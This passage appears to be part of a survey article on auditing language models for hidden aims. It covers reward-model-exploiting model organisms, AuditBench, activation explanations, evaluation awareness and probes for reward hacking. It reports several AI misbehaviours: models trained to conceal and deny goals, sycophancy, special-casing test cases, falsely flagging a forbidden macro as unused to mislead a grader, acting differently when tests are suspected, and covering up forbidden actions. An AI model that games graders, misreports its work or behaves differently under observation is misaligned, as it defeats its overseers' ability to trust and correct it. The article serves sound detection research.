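where Ŝ is the model's own estimate of the score a grader would give. If it has learned that graders like chocolate, it puts chocolate in recipes. If it has learned that they dislike some feature of a programming language, it avoids that feature in code. These outputs have no words in common, and no single input sets them all off. They belong together only because of what they are about, namely the supposed tastes of graders.

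An auditor could list every odd output and still not know a model's hidden aim, because the same output can have different causes. A model that adds chocolate to recipes might be pursuing a hidden aim, or it might have learned from a lot of desserts. Asking the model may not help either, since someone could have trained it to deny the aim. It might also behave well whenever it suspects a test.

### A model that exploits its graders

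In 2025, Marks and colleagues built a model organism, a language model deliberately given a hidden aim. It tries to do whatever it believes reward models score highly. Reward models are networks that score another model's answers, and developers often use them during training.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a model trained in two stages. In the first, its training text included documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models. These ranged from harmless ones, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, to ones that could hurt people, such as an aversion to advising users to see a doctor. In the second stage, the model learned to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide this. If it also acts on the other five, which appeared only in the documents, it probably has a general aim and not just 47 separate habits.

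Marks and colleagues then asked teams of people who did not know the aim to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that earlier successes on this task depended on access to the training data, which included the documents about the Oxford paper. A company that buys a finished model rarely has the training data, and a real aim might not come from documents that state it so plainly.

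*Diff Mining* (2026) found the theme by comparing output probabilities instead of activations. The tokens that stood out included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that appears in one of the 52 preferences. Several others were forms of "AI", which fits because all the preferences concern AI reward models. The method needs a second model for comparison, such as the version before fine-tuning, and someone still has to work out how tokens like "chocolate" and "Kotlin" are related.

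### The automated audit of May 2026

People who have learned the answer can't repeat the exercise, so Bricken and colleagues replaced the teams with language-model agents in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025). The agents could find the aim with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model organism, but failed with one whose training data left out the documents about the Oxford paper. The successful autoencoder may therefore have been mainly a complicated way to search for incriminating text.

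For their own audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder only on general data. The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it had no knowledge of the original exercise. The agent could talk to the audited model, and in some conditions it could also use the autoencoders or search the training data. At the end of each run, it reported the root cause of the model's behaviour and every odd behaviour it had found.

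Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. To win, a report had to go beyond noticing the chocolate and establish that the model knew about reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon. It could do this, for example, by naming the Oxford study or by pointing to internal states in which the model labelled its own behaviour as such a bias.

The researchers added credit for internal evidence because an earlier rubric undervalued such evidence. Two of them graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the rubric until the grader agreed with them, then left it unchanged. The added credit is reasonable, but it helps agents that have internal tools. Agreement on the reports used for tuning is also only weak evidence that the grader scored the other reports correctly.

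| Training data the agent could search | Effect of text explanations | Effect of sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | Some runs found the root cause, which earlier tools had not done reliably | No reliable gain |
| Pretraining data only | No gain, because search alone did well | No reliable gain |
| All training data | Higher win rate | No reliable gain |

Agents that could search only the pretraining data did better than agents that could search all the data. The agents with all the data seemed to assume that the fault came from the later stages of training, and mostly searched there. The agents with only the pretraining data often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once.

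MindStudio's *Anthropic's NLA Auditor Experiment* puts the win rate at 12–15% with text explanations and under 3% without them. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) also gives 12–15%. These figures probably refer to audits without training data, since search alone did well on the pretraining data.

A tool that succeeds in only 13% of runs can still be useful if an auditor can repeat the run. Ten independent runs would include at least one success 75% of the time, compared with 26% at a success rate of 3%. The auditor would also get several wrong or incomplete reports and would need to test the hypotheses in them, but testing hypotheses is often easier than thinking of the right one.

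In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then read explanations of the model's activations during that answer. Some explanations, most often those for the token that opens the assistant's turn, described the behaviour as a known reward-model bias. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias in general. General text rarely discusses reward-model bias, so a sparse autoencoder trained on such text is unlikely to learn a feature for it.

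The natural language autoencoder had an advantage here, because its verbaliser began as a copy of the model organism and so had already learned about the Oxford paper. It is therefore hard to know how much of an explanation came from the activation and how much from the verbaliser's memory. There is some evidence that the activation mattered, since explanations of activations from just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward models, while those from two-thirds of the way through mentioned particular biases but not reward models. An auditor who used only the later layer would probably have missed the root cause.

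The text explanations mainly helped agents connect a behaviour they had already seen to its cause. They did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found.

### Internal tools against plain questioning

A result from one model organism may not hold for others. AuditBench contains 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours. One model flatters every user, another subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Sheshadri and colleagues made four models for each behaviour. They trained some on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour and others on documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder method or a stronger one that also penalised confessions.

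The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. This standard is generous because a real auditor would have to check all ten.

| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
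| Writing the user's next message, prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Fixing the start of the answer, prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all work by querying the model. A helper model generated many different prompts for these tools, and without it they were no better than ordinary chat. When text completion was available only without the helper, the agent never tried it in two-thirds of its runs.

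How well the internal tools worked depended on how the researchers had trained the target. Sheshadri and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. On models trained on documents with the milder training against confession, these tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models trained on conversations with the same milder training, they made little difference. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered success by nearly four percentage points. On the hardest models, which combined training on conversations with the stronger training against confession, no tool of any kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

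Internal tools made a large difference in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation when asked about specific laws. The agent identified this in one of 16 runs with ordinary chat, eight with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle, but in 15 with two of the query-based tools. No internal tool helped with the model that praised Anthropic researchers, but the agent found the answer in 14 or 15 of 16 runs by having the model write the user's next message. The model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which prompted the agent to test how the model treated people from different companies.

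Good evidence did not always lead to a correct guess. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that handled only the test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Steering models towards honesty was misleading because they often reported faults they did not have.

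A more capable agent might make better use of internal evidence. AuditBench also did not test a natural language autoencoder, and each of its models was deliberately trained to show one behaviour, which may leave clearer traces than a behaviour that emerges gradually. Its results conflict less with the May 2026 audit than they first appear to, because agents in AuditBench have to identify a behaviour, and the text explanations did not significantly help with that in the May audit either. The explanations did help with the root cause, which AuditBench does not test separately.

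### When a model suspects a test

Behavioural audits assume that a model acts under test as it would in ordinary use. That assumption can fail when a model recognises that someone is testing it, which is called evaluation awareness. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. According to Smith and his colleagues at Google DeepMind, the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers then subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. Such an intervention can have side effects, so the 8% rate does not directly measure how the model behaves outside tests.

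A model may also suspect a test without mentioning it. One of Anthropic's scenarios tests whether a model will blackmail an engineer after learning that he is about to replace it and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But the text explanations of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

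To measure this more systematically, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had a grader read the explanation for each. They counted a transcript as aware if any of the 50 explanations indicated that the model recognised a test. The grader agreed with human judgements on 97% of 186 explanations, which shows that it reads the explanations well but not that they are correct. Since nobody can observe what the model believes, the researchers checked whether the measure rose and fell when it should.

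They first compared tests with ordinary use. The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced any suspicion. Among 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using the coding tool Claude Code, it flagged two (4%), both about designing evaluations. With so few transcripts, the true rate in such use could be between about 0.5% and 14%, so a result just above 5% on one evaluation is not strong evidence. Larger gaps are more convincing, such as the one Dubach reports between 26% on SWE-bench, a set of software problems, and under 1% in real conversations on Claude.ai.

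The researchers also changed the activations directly by adding or subtracting a direction associated with being tested. On all six evaluations they tried, adding the direction raised the measure and subtracting it lowered the measure. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the explanations may just describe the direction the researchers inserted.

The last manipulation changed only the wording of the tests. Claude rewrote prompts from eleven evaluations so that they looked more like ordinary requests. One multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. The measure was the same or lower on all eleven, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

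Together these results make it likely that the measure responds to something like suspicion. They do not make it a calibrated estimate of belief, so a score of 20% does not mean that the model thinks there is a 20% chance of a test. One reason is the rule that a single explanation out of 50 is enough. If each explanation independently has a probability q of indicating awareness, the share of transcripts flagged is

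1 − (1 − q)^50

With q at 0.5%, this gives 22%. If the researchers had sampled ten tokens instead of 50, the same model would have scored 5%.

The measure can also be too low. In the blackmail scenario, the model voiced suspicion of a test more often than the explanations revealed it, partly because tokens sampled at random from a long response tend to miss the short passage that states the suspicion. Even explanations of tokens right next to that passage did not mention a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

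Asking the model afterwards whether it was in a test would be simpler, but the model could then reread the whole conversation and notice clues it had missed at the time, and it might not answer honestly.

Auditors can also make the tests more realistic. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an automated auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. Their measure of how well its transcripts passed for real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The models' rate of cheating on tasks did not change significantly, so the artificial look of the earlier tests probably had little effect on it.

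### Audits and monitors in current use

Anthropic investigated Claude Opus 4 for hidden goals before releasing it. In January 2026 it tested its audit process on models trained to sabotage the company. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of two harmless models. Random guessing would get all five right one time in 32. However, the saboteurs had not learned to conceal what they were doing, so the result provides little evidence about hidden aims.

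Internal evidence has since contributed to real audits. During training, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without macros (small automated scripts). It used one anyway and set a variable to indicate that it had not. Its output contained no reasoning about this, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that explanations of its activations described the variable as a way to mislead a grader. An auditor could have caught the false statement by reading the code. The explanations added a possible motive, though such explanations can be confabulated.

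Auditors examine selected transcripts, but a monitor has to check a model continuously while it works. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team finds it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly.

Probes take much less compute to run than text explanations. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026) describes probes for reward hacking, which means satisfying the measure of success without doing what the developers wanted. It reports reward hacking in 50–96% of attempts by three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three benchmarks for agents. The figures are so high partly because they include reasoning about hidden tests and copying remembered solutions despite instructions to solve the problem independently, as well as manipulation.

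To find an internal signal, they compared activations h on simple made-up coding examples with and without cheating:

d = average h with cheating − average h without cheating

The product d · h then measures how far any new activation lies in the direction of cheating. Goodfire also looked for the passages of ordinary internet text that activated this direction most. One described computers designed to do well on speed tests but not in normal use, and another described an image program that cheated by hiding information in its output. Neither resembles the coding examples, so the direction seems to represent something more general than bad code.

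Goodfire reports that the probes caught cases missed by a language model monitoring the agents' written reasoning, and that they generalised well beyond their training data. Developers could use the probes to pause a training run while a model is cheating, or to find impossible tasks that encourage cheating.

A monitor can be useful even if the direction it reads does not help cause the behaviour, as long as the two reliably occur together. But where cheating is rare, most of its alarms could be false, as with backdoor detectors. A direction that represents the idea of cheating might also be active when an honest model helps someone write about exam fraud.

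### Complete explanations or usable tools

Many of these tools came from research that aimed to explain everything a network does. In December 2025, Smith and his colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's team had stopped pursuing that goal directly. They had been disappointed by progress towards it, including their own, and most existing methods struggled with the behaviour that now matters, such as long reasoning and agents that use tools. They also pointed out that networks can compensate for a removed part, which makes causal tests harder to interpret.

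Their experience with sparse autoencoders influenced the decision. They spent much of 2024 improving how accurately these networks reconstruct activations, but learned little about whether the networks were useful. They learned far more from practical tasks, such as testing their prediction that classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features would cope better with unfamiliar data, which seems to have been mostly wrong. They still think sparse autoencoders are good for finding things nobody thought to look for, but the best method in the Sonnet 4.5 audit used a direction calculated from a single pair of prompts.

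They now recommend judging research by proxy tasks, measurable problems that stand in for the real goal. One example is finding the hidden aim of a model organism. Researchers should try the simplest method first and develop a new one only if that fails. They acknowledge that a proxy task can mislead too, giving the example of a lie detector that only catches a model when it explicitly admits that it should lie.

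Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change a year later. Lindsey writes that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what models are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why.

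In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, argues that the field should keep aiming for completeness. He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which can mislead the programmer, whereas a debugger reveals wrong assumptions the programmer did not know they were making. He also argues that if researchers know why a safety method works, it is more likely to keep working on future systems, or at least to give some warning before it fails.

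Gao finds recent progress encouraging. A well-known 2022 circuit for identifying indirect objects used more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. His team has since explained behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons, though partly because they trained the models from scratch to be easy to interpret. He also says that every existing method scores zero on the strictest available tests. This leaves much room for measurable progress, but it also shows that the field is far from completeness.

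One reply to Gao's essay questions whether the goal is achievable. To answer even one question about a model with certainty, a person would have to understand the whole model, because they would need to show that no hidden structure anywhere in it invalidates the answer. If researchers settle for answers that are only more robust, it is unclear how their work differs from pragmatic research. The reply still supports much of the ambitious research because that research may produce methods that work on very different future systems. Barez and colleagues also treat the ambitious and pragmatic approaches as separate, with different trade-offs.

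In the discussion of Smith and his colleagues' post, one critic of the pragmatic turn objected that choosing research by its expected usefulness could steer people away from the most important work, because nobody could have foreseen the uses of Newton's or Darwin's discoveries. Others replied that most progress comes from small improvements, which could reduce risk substantially. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that measures of usefulness crowd out understanding, and that natural language autoencoders provide neither usefulness nor understanding, because they can invent a model's thoughts and nobody can trace which part of an activation led to an explanation. Both faults are real, but the May 2026 audit is evidence that the explanations can still be useful.

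Commercial interest in the older ambition remains. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's research on readable neurons.

The approach an auditor needs depends partly on the conclusion they want to draw. They can show that a model has a hidden aim with one good lead and a way to test it, ignoring most of the network, but showing that it has none requires them to account for all the parts they have not examined. Complete understanding would justify that conclusion, but nobody has it for a large language model. The practical alternative is to measure how often an audit misses known aims in model organisms. On AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51%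 for the easiest type of model and 22% for the hardest, and Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which type future models will resemble more.
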